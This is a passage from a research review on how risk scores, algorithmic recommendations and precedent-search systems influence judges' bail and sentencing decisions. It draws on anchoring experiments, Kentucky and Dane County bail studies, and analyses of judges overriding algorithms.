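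The search requirement makes it harder for an individual judge to depart from a past case than to follow it. Under measures the Supreme People's Court issued in 2021, a panel whose proposed result conflicts with a Guiding Case or one of that court's own judgments should suggest sending the case to a meeting of professional judges. Yuan reports that such meetings are generally very cautious about supporting a departure. A judge who follows the earlier case avoids the meeting and can cite that case if the decision is later criticised, just as a judge can cite a risk score's recommendation.

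This argument shows that judges have an incentive, but it is harder to show that they act on it. 樊 (2025), in *被敞视的法官*, argues that digital supervision puts judges under constant observation by their superiors and tends to produce uniformity of form. University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) goes further and claims that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it. But it describes the courts from the perspective of litigants, who can't see the order in which a judge reasoned. Papagianneas makes no claim about how the platforms affect judges. But the Jiangxi court, which had every reason to present its platform as a success, admitted in its own report that some local courts barely used it and that judges were reluctant to object when a higher court revised their rulings.

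The judgments from 2019 to 2021 count against a strong version of the supervision argument, since courts openly ignored Guiding Cases and appeal courts rarely objected, but they fit a weaker version better. One judge wrote that a decision of the court directly above his had a "weak, latent binding force" on him. That court hears appeals from his decisions, and reversals harm a lower court's performance rating, so its past decisions may matter more to him than a Guiding Case from Beijing.

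Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness. His warning doesn't settle the matter either, because it did not change the ranking of cases or the referral to a meeting.

Both explanations predict that decisions will become more alike, so a fall in variation after 2020 wouldn't distinguish them. A better test would be which past decisions judges move towards. If judges are mainly learning from colleagues, a well-reasoned judgment from another province should influence them about as much as one from the court that hears their appeals, and it shouldn't matter whether a superior will read the search report. Researchers would need the internal search reports to check this. Until courts release them, greater uniformity could also mean that many judges copied the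 same early mistake. Chen and Li raise this danger about judges who defer to past decisions without reflection.

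## Does a number shown before a decision pull the decision towards it?

In experiments, a bare figure, such as a length of sentence or a percentage risk, pulls legal professionals' decisions towards it, even when they know it came from a throw of dice. Unlike a past case, such a figure gives a judge no facts or reasons to compare with the case at hand. Judges sentencing real defendants have also followed miscalculated guideline figures, although for violent crimes they did so mainly when the mistake favoured the defendant.

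### Sentencing after a throw of dice

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, tested whether an obviously irrelevant number would pull legal professionals' sentences towards it. In one experiment, described in Englich's *Blind or Biased?* (2006), junior lawyers with some experience of criminal trials read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. Each participant then threw dice to set the prosecutor's sentencing demand and wrote the result on their questionnaire. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was always either three or nine months on probation. Participants marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, then passed sentence as the judge.

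The sentences ranged from one to twelve months, and participants whose dice gave the higher demand chose longer ones. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that covers this experiment, reports a sample of 52 people and a difference of 0.80 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was three months, which is plausible for that range, the dice made a difference of about two and a half months. Yet 79 per cent of participants said the demand wasn't relevant to their sentence. They may have been unaware of its effect, or they may have thought the question was about whether it should matter.

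Another experiment used the same theft and the same two demands with 39 judges and prosecutors, who averaged 13 years' experience. The researchers told them that the demand was a random number, but their sentences still differed by 0.71 standard deviations between the two demands. Englich concedes that some of them may not have believed the number was random, which is why the junior lawyers threw the dice themselves.

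*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an earlier experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered the student's demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months. That difference is about 36 per cent of the 22-month gap between the demands.

All of these experiments were small. With 39 people in two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.65 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 39 judges and prosecutors runs from just above zero to about 1.4 standard deviations.

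### Experts, laypeople and irrelevant figures

Pooling many experiments reduces this problem. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, who awarded damages or set punishments in simulated cases. People who saw a figure differed from people who saw none by 0.58 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73). If answers follow a bell curve, about 72 per cent of the people who saw a high figure would exceed the average of those who saw none. Where experimenters compared a high figure with a low one, the difference was larger, at 0.91 standard deviations, because each group moves towards its own figure. The difference of 0.58 is closer to influence as defined earlier.

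Bystranowski and colleagues also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that experiments without a clear effect were less likely to be published, so the true averages are probably lower. Correcting for this bias probably wouldn't eliminate the anchoring effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from many fields, reports an average effect size of 0.825, and the effect remains large after accounting for extensive publication bias. But it also reports a weaker effect, or none, for numbers that people come across by chance. A judge who has to read a risk score before ruling is therefore probably more susceptible to anchoring than one who happens to see a number in the file.

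It is less clear whether expertise protects people from this pull. Bystranowski and colleagues expected professionals to resist it better than laypeople, partly because professionals can compare the number with figures from past cases. They describe their evidence that expertise matters as preliminary. Of the 2,177 participants they counted as legal professionals, 244 were law students. Few experiments gave the same case to both professionals and laypeople, so differences between the cases could explain a gap between the two groups. According to Englich, experienced judges followed the prosecutor's demand as closely as junior lawyers did, but felt more certain about their sentences.

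Results also vary widely among professionals. In one experiment on international arbitrators, the groups that saw high and low figures differed by 1.75 standard deviations. In a second experiment by the same team, the differences were only 0.03 and 0.36. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries. One of their anchors shifted awards by 0.95 standard deviations among 58 American judges and by 0.46 among 112 Canadian judges. Judges also imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, perhaps because the same sentence is a larger number in months.

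For advisory tools, it matters even more whether a relevant figure affects decisions more than an irrelevant one. If it doesn't, judges are responding to the number and ignoring its bearing on the case. Bystranowski and colleagues classed awards in similar cases as relevant, demands by one of the parties as potentially relevant, and awards on a television court show as irrelevant. They expected relevant figures to have the larger effect, but again found only preliminary evidence that relevance matters.

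It is unsettled whether relevant figures have a stronger pull than irrelevant ones. Two experiments by the same pair of researchers, both included in the meta-analysis, gave different results. In one, seeing a high figure rather than a low one moved participants by 1.49 standard deviations when the figures were relevant and by 0.74 when they weren't. In the other, which compared each figure with no figure, an irrelevant figure moved participants by 0.69 standard deviations, a prosecutor's by 0.66 and a judge's by 0.54. Each comparison involved only 30 to 44 people, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two results.

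Psychologists also disagree about why anchoring happens. One theory is that comparing the theft with nine months brings to mind facts that would justify nine months, such as the eleven earlier thefts. Another is that people's view of the crime stays the same and only the scale shifts, so "fairly severe" comes to mean eight months instead of five. The first theory predicts a stronger effect when people must say whether the figure is too high or too low. The second predicts a weaker effect when the scale has a fixed maximum. Palo Alto University's summary of the meta-analysis quotes Bystranowski and colleagues as reporting that neither prediction held, and that absurdly high demands have a weaker effect but still raise the result.

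### When the guideline figure was wrong

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, studied wrong recommendations in real cases in Maryland, which has advisory sentencing guidelines. A court professional enters the facts of the case on a worksheet, which produces a recommended sentence that the judge is free to depart from. Sometimes the recommendation doesn't match the facts on the worksheet, apparently because someone made a mistake.

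Suppose two defendants have committed the same crime and have the same record. The correct recommendation for both is six years, but an error on one worksheet changes it to four. Across many such pairs, judges who responded only to the facts would give the same average sentence with either figure. If the defendants with the lower figure get shorter sentences on average, the figure itself has influenced the judges.

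The errors influenced sentences for violent crimes and drug offences. For violent crimes, judges readily followed figures that were too low but discounted figures that were too high. Bushway and colleagues found no such asymmetry for property and drug offences, which are simpler and more common.

The Maryland evidence is stronger than evidence from vignettes, which are short written cases that participants are asked to decide. A number stands out in a vignette because there are only a few pages of facts, and no one is actually sentenced. Some participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for. The Maryland judges were sentencing real people after hearing arguments from both sides, and they had no reason to think that anyone was testing their response to a mistake.

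Unlike the numbers in the dice experiment, these errors were not randomly assigned, which weakens the design. They were more common for rarer types of offence and among staff who completed fewer worksheets. Bushway and colleagues therefore have to assume that, among comparable cases, an error is unrelated to how severe the judge would otherwise have been. They argue that the errors look accidental. But if some lawyers deliberately understated a violent offence as part of a plea bargain, the bargain would produce both the low figure and the short sentence, making it look as if judges were following the figure.

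The Maryland judges also had a reason to trust the number they were given, unlike people shown a number they know to be random. Guideline figures are normally correct, so a judge can reasonably give one some weight without repeating the calculation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the study as evidence consistent with anchoring, but the asymmetry for violent crimes fits that explanation less well, since an anchor should pull in both directions. The judges may have wanted to be more lenient than the guidelines and followed a figure that let them, which would be selective adherence. Or they may have been more likely to notice a figure that was too high, perhaps because defence lawyers pointed it out.

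The errors had little effect on how long people spent in prison. Parole boards, which decide on early release, counteracted most of the guidelines' remaining influence. A wrong figure can therefore change the judge's decision but have little effect on the defendant if someone later reviews the case.

### Laypeople who saw a risk score

Researchers have also tested whether a figure from an algorithm changes people's predictions about defendants. In one of two early laboratory studies from 2019, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after receiving algorithmic advice, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Their 2026 review still cites only these two studies on the effect of such advice in the laboratory, so the findings call for caution.

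The second study, by Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 per cent, how likely each one was to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. A random half or so of the participants also saw a risk score. Green and Chen had built the score from American court records, and it was about as accurate as the tools that courts use. They chose only defendants whom courts had in fact released, so they knew what each one had done. Payment depended on accuracy:

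$$\text{reward} = 1 - (\text{prediction} - \text{outcome})^2$$

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. For a defendant who kept to the terms, a prediction of 20 per cent earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a prediction of 80 per cent earns 0.36.

| Who made the predictions | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
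| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score made participants more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying it. Of the 156 who described their strategy, the ten who said they followed the score completely earned the most. Participants couldn't tell how accurate the score was, and those who felt more confident in their own predictions did worse. They had a fair idea of how strongly the score had influenced them, unlike the lawyers who called the dice irrelevant.

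The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Of the defendants in Green and Chen's source data, 29.8 per cent broke the terms of release. If the 500 profiles in the experiment were similar, someone who answered "30 per cent" every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the average participant with the score. Much of the benefit probably came from correcting people who greatly overestimated the risk. The score lowered estimates by 14 percentage points on average when it was below the average estimate of people who hadn't seen it, but raised them by only about 7 when it was above.

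Green and Chen measured influence much like the weight of advice, but compared two groups of people instead of one person's first and final answers. Average influence was 0.61, so people moved more than halfway to the score. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimates, influence was almost the same for black defendants (0.61) and white defendants (0.60). When the score was higher, influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = 0.02).

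A higher score raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a small difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Green and Chen get a clearer result (p = 0.003) by counting every prediction separately, but one person's predictions aren't independent of each other, so that figure probably overstates how certain the difference is.

Participants also gave a higher estimate than the score more often for black defendants (30 per cent of predictions) than for white defendants (22 per cent). Race itself didn't explain this difference once Green and Chen took account of other characteristics, such as earlier arrests and convictions, which the black defendants had more of on average. Participants seem to have counted criminal records twice, by raising their estimates because of a record that the score already included.

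Even so, people who saw the score achieved about 39 per cent of the possible reduction in false positives for each race. The false positive rate was still 18.3 per cent for black defendants and 9.0 per cent for white ones. A tool can make predictions more accurate for both groups and still leave a large racial gap, while influencing people more when it points to a higher risk for a black defendant.

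### Why a random number can look stronger than an algorithm

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the effect of algorithmic advice in these two studies modest, which fits the 7 per cent better than the 0.61. The two results look so different partly because they measure different things.

Counting changed yes-or-no answers can understate how much a tool influences a reviewer. Suppose 100 defendants have estimated risks spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and a reviewer predicts "yes" for anyone above 50. A tool that raises every estimate by 7 points changes the answer only for the seven defendants who were just below the line. If the answers were given in months or percentages, the same tool would appear to have influenced every decision. Damages and sentences are set on such a scale, but release or detention is often a yes-or-no decision. Anchoring was no weaker in experiments whose scale had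 an upper limit, so such a limit doesn't seem to matter.

The 7 per cent is a share of all cases, including those in which the participant already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change. If participants initially agreed in two-thirds of cases, and every change was towards the advice, they changed their decision in about 21 per cent of the cases where they disagreed.

Another difference is whether people have already formed a view. Participants who change a prediction must abandon their own answer, and people tend to give their own opinions extra weight. The lawyers in the dice experiment hadn't yet named a sentence when they saw the demand, and Green and Chen's participants saw the score together with the profile. Of Green and Chen's participants who described their strategy, about half used the score as a starting point, while 37 per cent made their own judgment first and then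 took the score into account. The two groups were equally accurate, but they chose their own strategies, so this doesn't show what would happen if everyone had to answer before seeing the score.

The anchoring experiments can be put on the same scale as Green and Chen's result. Suppose that judges would impose *x* months unaided and move a fraction *w* of the way towards whatever demand they see. The student prosecutor's two demands then lead to these sentences:

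$$x + w(34 - x) \quad \text{and} \quad x + w(12 - x)$$

The difference between them, 22*w*, was almost 8 months, so *w* is about 0.36, compared with 0.61 for the risk score. The algorithm's figure therefore pulled laypeople more than the student's figure pulled judges, but laypeople also had more reason to follow it, because it contained useful information. The comparison is rough because the people and the tasks both differed.

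A score would probably influence judges less than it influenced Green and Chen's participants. Those participants had only a short profile of each defendant, so the score was a large part of what they knew. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that real judges also receive police reports, victims' statements and other material that laboratory profiles leave out. Judges also hear figures from both the prosecution and the defence, and it is still unclear how much a second figure weakens the pull of the first.

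## Do risk scores and recommendations change what judges decide?

Risk scores and recommendations change some decisions, but their effect on a court's overall decisions varies widely. In Kentucky, a recommendation against money bail raised the share of defendants who avoided it by about 15 percentage points, even though judges could already hear each defendant's risk level. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a score and recommendation raised agreement with the advice by less than 6 percentage points and barely changed the overall use of cash bail.

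### Kentucky added a recommendation to an existing score

Money bail is a deposit that a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay the $7,500 bail the judge set and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Kentucky judges usually make this decision in a few minutes by phone. A court officer calls the judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and describes the case. From March 2011, officers scored defendants with a 12-question checklist. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Officers told the judge the risk level but not the score.

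In June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The checklist stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this sequence to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the information. Most tools introduce both at once, so a change in decisions could come from either. Kentucky judges who had already been hearing the risk levels learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, so if their decisions changed, the recommendation itself probably mattered.

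The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90 per cent of cases qualified for it, but judges had been releasing only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched the judges' existing practice. Legislators chose the higher cut-off as a matter of policy and could have set a much stricter one using the same risk scores.

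She compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the law. She used high-risk defendants as the comparison group, since a general move towards leniency would have benefited them too. Their chances of avoiding money bail hardly changed, while those of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose sharply.

| Defendants | No money bail before the law | Increase | Share of money-bail decisions that changed |
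|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points | 22% |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 14.8 points | 37% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10.1 points | 12% |

The last column shows the increase divided by the share of defendants who would otherwise have faced money bail. For the whole group, that is 15/69, or about 22 per cent, assuming that no judge became harsher in response. Judges changed their decision to match the recommendation about three times as often for defendants with no points as for those just under the cut-off. They apparently still looked at the case and followed the recommendation mostly when it seemed safe.

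The 15 points are an upper limit on the recommendation's effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Before the law, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the call, so some judges may have changed their decisions because they started hearing it.

Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. After the law took effect, those just below it avoided money bail more often, by 12.7 percentage points. But the two groups also had different risk labels, and the higher-scoring group had more felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points as the estimated effect of the recommendation.

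She then estimated how often judges had used the levels before they had to. At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the recommendation is the same on both sides, so only the label should matter. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who ignored the levels account for the difference, judges had been using them in 7.9/9.9, or about 80 per cent, of cases. The "high" label can then account for at most 6.5/0.8 = 8.1 points, and the remaining 20 per cent of cases for at most a fifth of that:

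$$6.2 - 0.2 \times 8.1 \approx 4.6$$

The recommendation alone therefore increased the share of defendants avoiding money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points near the cut-off. Just above the cut-off, 16 per cent of defendants avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

A simpler check, limited to people accused of a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, gives a larger figure. Judges could already tell that these people were low risk, so the label added no information. Before the law, two-thirds of them avoided money bail, and the law raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

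The main weakness is that the data cover less than three months before the law, which makes the earlier gaps imprecise. The law also had about 110 sections, including one directing police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright removed the affected offences from her data, but she can't rule out that another part of the law influenced how judges treated lower-risk defendants.

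### Cover for a lenient decision

If a judge releases a defendant at a bail hearing and the defendant then commits a crime, newspapers can name the judge, whereas an unnecessary detention goes unnoticed. Albright argues that a lenient recommendation partly protects the judge who releases a defendant, because some of the blame for a later crime goes to the legislature.

She sets this out in a model in which judges care only about damage to their reputation. They impose money bail when leniency has the higher expected cost:

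$$P(\text{misconduct}) \times c_{\text{misconduct}} > P(\text{detention}) \times c_{\text{detention}}$$

Here *c* is the judge's loss from each outcome. Misconduct after money bail brings the judge no loss in the model, because the harsh decision then looks right. Suppose criticism for misconduct after a lenient decision is a loss of 10 units, detaining someone is a loss of 3, and half of the defendants given money bail are detained because they can't pay it. Money bail then has an expected loss of 1.5, and the judge imposes it on anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 15 per cent. If a recommendation reduces the loss from criticism to 6 units, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. Defendants with a risk between 15 and 25 per cent are now released without money bail, although the judge's opinion of them hasn't changed.

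Albright found that leniency increased at every score from 0 to 13. This is consistent with recommendations reducing blame, which should have increased leniency wherever the recommendation applied. If recommendations only gave judges predictions, the law should have made no difference to judges who already used the levels.

Her direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. According to a news report she cites, judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Harsh advice can increase the blame officials face for leniency. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal over low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail didn't fit the risk assessment.

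The same motive might explain why Maryland judges followed mistakenly low guideline figures for violent crimes more readily than mistakenly high ones. A low figure would have helped a judge defend a short sentence.

But the Kentucky results fit other explanations about as well. A level such as "moderate" ranks defendants but doesn't show how many of them miss court, so judges may have inferred from the recommendation that the risk was lower than they had thought. Judges may also have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes. In a call of a few minutes, having to give even a two-word explanation for departing from the recommendation may be enough to make it the default.

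Researchers could distinguish blame from these explanations by studying periods when judges fear it most. Albright cites research showing that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime. If recommendations shield judges from blame, this reaction should be weaker when the recommendation is lenient.

### Agreement without much influence in Dane County

The Dane County trial tested the Public Safety Assessment by giving it to a judge in some cases and withholding it in others (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases only, staff gave the judge a printout with the risk scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. Prosecutors couldn't see the next number, so they couldn't steer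 a case into either group.

The judge always had other information, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or criminal record.

The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first 12 months of a trial that assigned cases for about 30 months. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges agreed with the tool in 70 per cent of cases, but the counts reported earlier show that this is the rate when judges did not have the printout (69.9 per cent). When they had it, the rate was 75.5 per cent, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the printout.

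Counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues show what the printout changed.

| Recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

The printout moved the judge towards its advice, sometimes to more cash bail and sometimes to less, but the two effects almost cancelled out overall. By the responsiveness formula introduced earlier, the judge gave way in about 5.6/30.1, or 19 per cent, of disagreements. Part of that response may be to the criminal history on the printout rather than to the advice.

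The effect may also differ between groups of defendants. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, although the score doesn't use gender. The share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79 to 84 per cent, while the share for men fell from 74 to 72 per cent. Only 400 of the defendants were women, so these changes could be due to chance. The study found no substantial effect on racial differences.

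### Did the judge make fewer mistakes?

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between the two groups. They counted a decision as an error if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or required cash bail from someone who would have done neither without it. The second kind of error can't be observed in any single case, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often it happens in each group.

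Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants. Because they were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If 600 people in the group with the printout receive a signature bond and behave well, compared with 580 in the other group, the printout has spared 20 well-behaved people from cash bail. The researcher doesn't need to know how many people in total would behave well on a signature bond.

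This method gives small differences in opposite directions when applied to the outcome counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data. With the printout, errors about missed court dates were 0.8 percentage points more common, and errors about new crimes were 1.7 percentage points less common. Each difference has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, before adjusting for defendants' characteristics.

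That is too imprecise to detect most plausible improvements. The printout shifted a net 5.6 per cent of decisions towards the advice. If two-thirds of those changes corrected a mistake and a third introduced one, errors would fall by 1.9 percentage points, half the standard error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered and conclude from its null result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The trial supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the printout had no effect on the quality of decisions.

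It also doesn't show that the judge ignored the printout. The increase in agreement is almost three times its standard error of 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### How far the trial's result applies

Only one judge took part in the trial, according to Raji and Liu. The random assignment of 1,891 cases gives a fairly good estimate of how that judge responded to the advice, but other judges might follow it far more or hardly at all.

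The same judge also saw some cases with the printout and some without it. Raji and Liu argue that this design can lead a judge to ignore the advice for the sake of consistency. A judge may also learn from the printouts which facts raise the score and apply the same reasoning to the cases without one. Either way, the trial would understate the effect of giving the judge a printout every time. If the judge had always received a printout and deferred to it in twice as many disagreements, agreement would have risen by about 11 points instead of 5.6.

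Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing the printout in one case affected the judge's decisions in later ones, and they found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test couldn't have detected a habit based on the overall share of cases with a printout. The test examined the order in which the judge saw cases with and without the printout, but the overall share stayed at about half, so reordering the cases wouldn't have changed such a habit.

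This criticism shows that the question remains open, but not that the trial's estimate is too low. If judges respond less as they see more warnings, the trial would overstate the effect of showing the printout in every case. Raji and Liu recommend trials that give some judges advice in a larger share of their cases than others, which would show whether that share matters.

The Public Safety Assessment is a simple tool that adds up points for nine factors, but its simplicity doesn't by itself explain its small effect in Dane County. Kentucky's checklist was just as simple, and decisions there changed much more. A more accurate system might still persuade judges more often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi accept that better technology might change the result, but they also report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods.

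### Virginia's score lost influence

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often departed from the score's advice. Sentences more lenient than advised were associated with the offender's age, marital status and employment. Black offenders received longer sentences relative to the advice, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider a possible sign of bias against people outside the judge's own group.

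Stevenson and Doleac also found that the score's effect on sentences declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find this reassuring, because automation bias would be more worrying if judges came to depend on the tool as they grew used to it.

But a declining effect doesn't necessarily mean that judges became more independent. Judges may have lost confidence in the score after seeing it fail. New judges may have replaced those whom the state had trained or encouraged to use it. Or judges may have learned which offenders receive low risk scores and no longer needed to consult the score, as can also happen with a display of past cases.

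A smaller average effect does not rule out automation bias, because a judge could reject most of the advice and still follow it where it is clearly wrong.

The decline in Virginia is some evidence that avoiding blame was not the main reason judges there followed the score. A recommendation should protect judges from criticism for as long as it is in force, unless critics stop accepting it as an excuse, whereas the effect of novelty or a publicity campaign should fade. Albright's estimates for Kentucky are averages over the first two years after the law, too short a period to show whether the effect lasted.

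### Is "modest" the right word?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have had "at most modest effects", based on the Dane County trial, the Virginia study, laboratory experiments and reviews of observational research. They don't cite Albright's study or Stevenson's 2018 study, which was the first to examine the Kentucky law. They acknowledge that their search wasn't exhaustive and that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

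Judges in Kentucky and Dane County usually kept to their own view when they disagreed with the advice. Kentucky judges gave way in about 22 per cent of the cases in which they would otherwise have imposed money bail, and Dane County judges gave way in 19 per cent of disagreements. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the Kentucky figure mainly measures the effect of adding a recommendation, while the Dane County figure measures the effect of a whole printout. Near Kentucky's cut-off, the recommendation alone changed only about 5 to 7 per cent of money-bail decisions.

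The effects on the two courts were nevertheless very different.

| | Kentucky, low and moderate risk | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which judges would have disagreed with the advice | 69% | 30% |
| Share of those cases in which they gave way | 22% | 19% |
| Direction of the advice where they disagreed | Always more lenient | Harsher in 69%, more lenient in 31% |
| Change in the use of money bail | 15 points lower | Less than 1 point higher |

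In Kentucky, the advice conflicted with the judges' usual practice in most cases and always favoured leniency, so even occasional compliance added up to a large change. An extra 15 people in every 100 avoided money bail, even though judges could set the recommendation aside with two words. In Dane County, the judge already agreed with most of the advice, and the changes went in both directions. "Modest" therefore describes how often judges defer to the advice better than how much a recommendation can change a court's decisions.

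The other evidence in the review also does not clearly show a modest effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which found that risk assessment reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 per cent. If 40 per cent of defendants would otherwise go to jail, about 30 per cent would go after risk assessment. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

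Immigration detention may be an example of a large effect in the other direction. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman in which release rates fell by half after US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may account for only part of the fall.

If the distance between the advice and existing practice explains much of the difference between courts, a legislature could change decisions substantially by moving a score cut-off, without improving the predictions. This effect probably has a limit, since Kentucky judges followed the advice less often as defendants' scores rose. An experiment could look for that limit by giving judges the same risk scores with randomly assigned cut-offs.

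## Why do judges depart from recommendations, and are they right to?

Judges say they depart from recommendations because a score gives too much weight to an old criminal record, misses something serious about the charge, or adds nothing to what they already know. It is harder to establish whether their departures improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates that about 90 per cent of bail judges in one large American city did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and that about 10 per cent did better.

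### What a jailed defendant would have done

When a judge overrides the tool, court records can show that releasing a defendant was a mistake but not that detaining one was, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 16 misbehave, a misconduct rate of 20 per cent. An algorithm releasing the same number would choose the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 70 of those 80 and jailed the other ten. Of the 70 released, 10 misbehaved. If none of the ten in jail would have misbehaved, the algorithm's rate would be 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. If all ten would have misbehaved, it would be 20/80, or 25 per cent. The judge's 20 per cent lies between the two, so we can't tell from this judge's records whether the judge or the algorithm chose better.

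The example gives the judge and the algorithm the same number of releases so that a difference in policy isn't mistaken for a difference in accuracy. A judge who is stricter than the tool's designers will override many release recommendations, even if the judge ranks defendants exactly as the tool does.

### Filling the gap with other judges' decisions

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases. Judges overrode 54 per cent of recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of recommendations to release.

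The court ran day and night with judges on a rota, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released just over 70 per cent and others more than 95 per cent. The lenient judges released some defendants like those the strict judges detained, which makes it possible to see what such defendants do when released.

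To use this, the researchers took all defendants up to a given score. For each judge, they plotted the share of this group the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The misconduct rate at that point estimates what would happen if everyone in the group were released, including the people some judges jailed. They repeated this at different score cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, and compared it with the rate of each judge who released the same share of defendants.

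In the invented example, suppose judges who release 90 per cent of the low-scoring defendants see 14 per cent of them misbehave, and judges who release 95 per cent see 14.5 per cent. Extending this trend gives 15 per cent at full release. The judge whose rate was 20 per cent therefore did 5 points worse than the algorithm.

Without the random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their method assumes that the line continues beyond the most lenient judge. When they stopped it at that judge and allowed for the best and worst cases among the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87 per cent of judges did worse.

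### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. They also estimate that 69 per cent did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, but this figure is much less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 41 to 97 per cent.

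A rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that the judges were unlikely to be jailing people much riskier than those they released. Of every 100 defendants, they released 83, and about 13 of those (15.9 per cent) misbehaved. If they had released all 100, an estimated 14.7 would have misbehaved. The 17 people they jailed would therefore have added only about 1.5 cases, a rate of 9 per cent. The standard error on that rate is about 6 points, so the two groups may have been equally risky.

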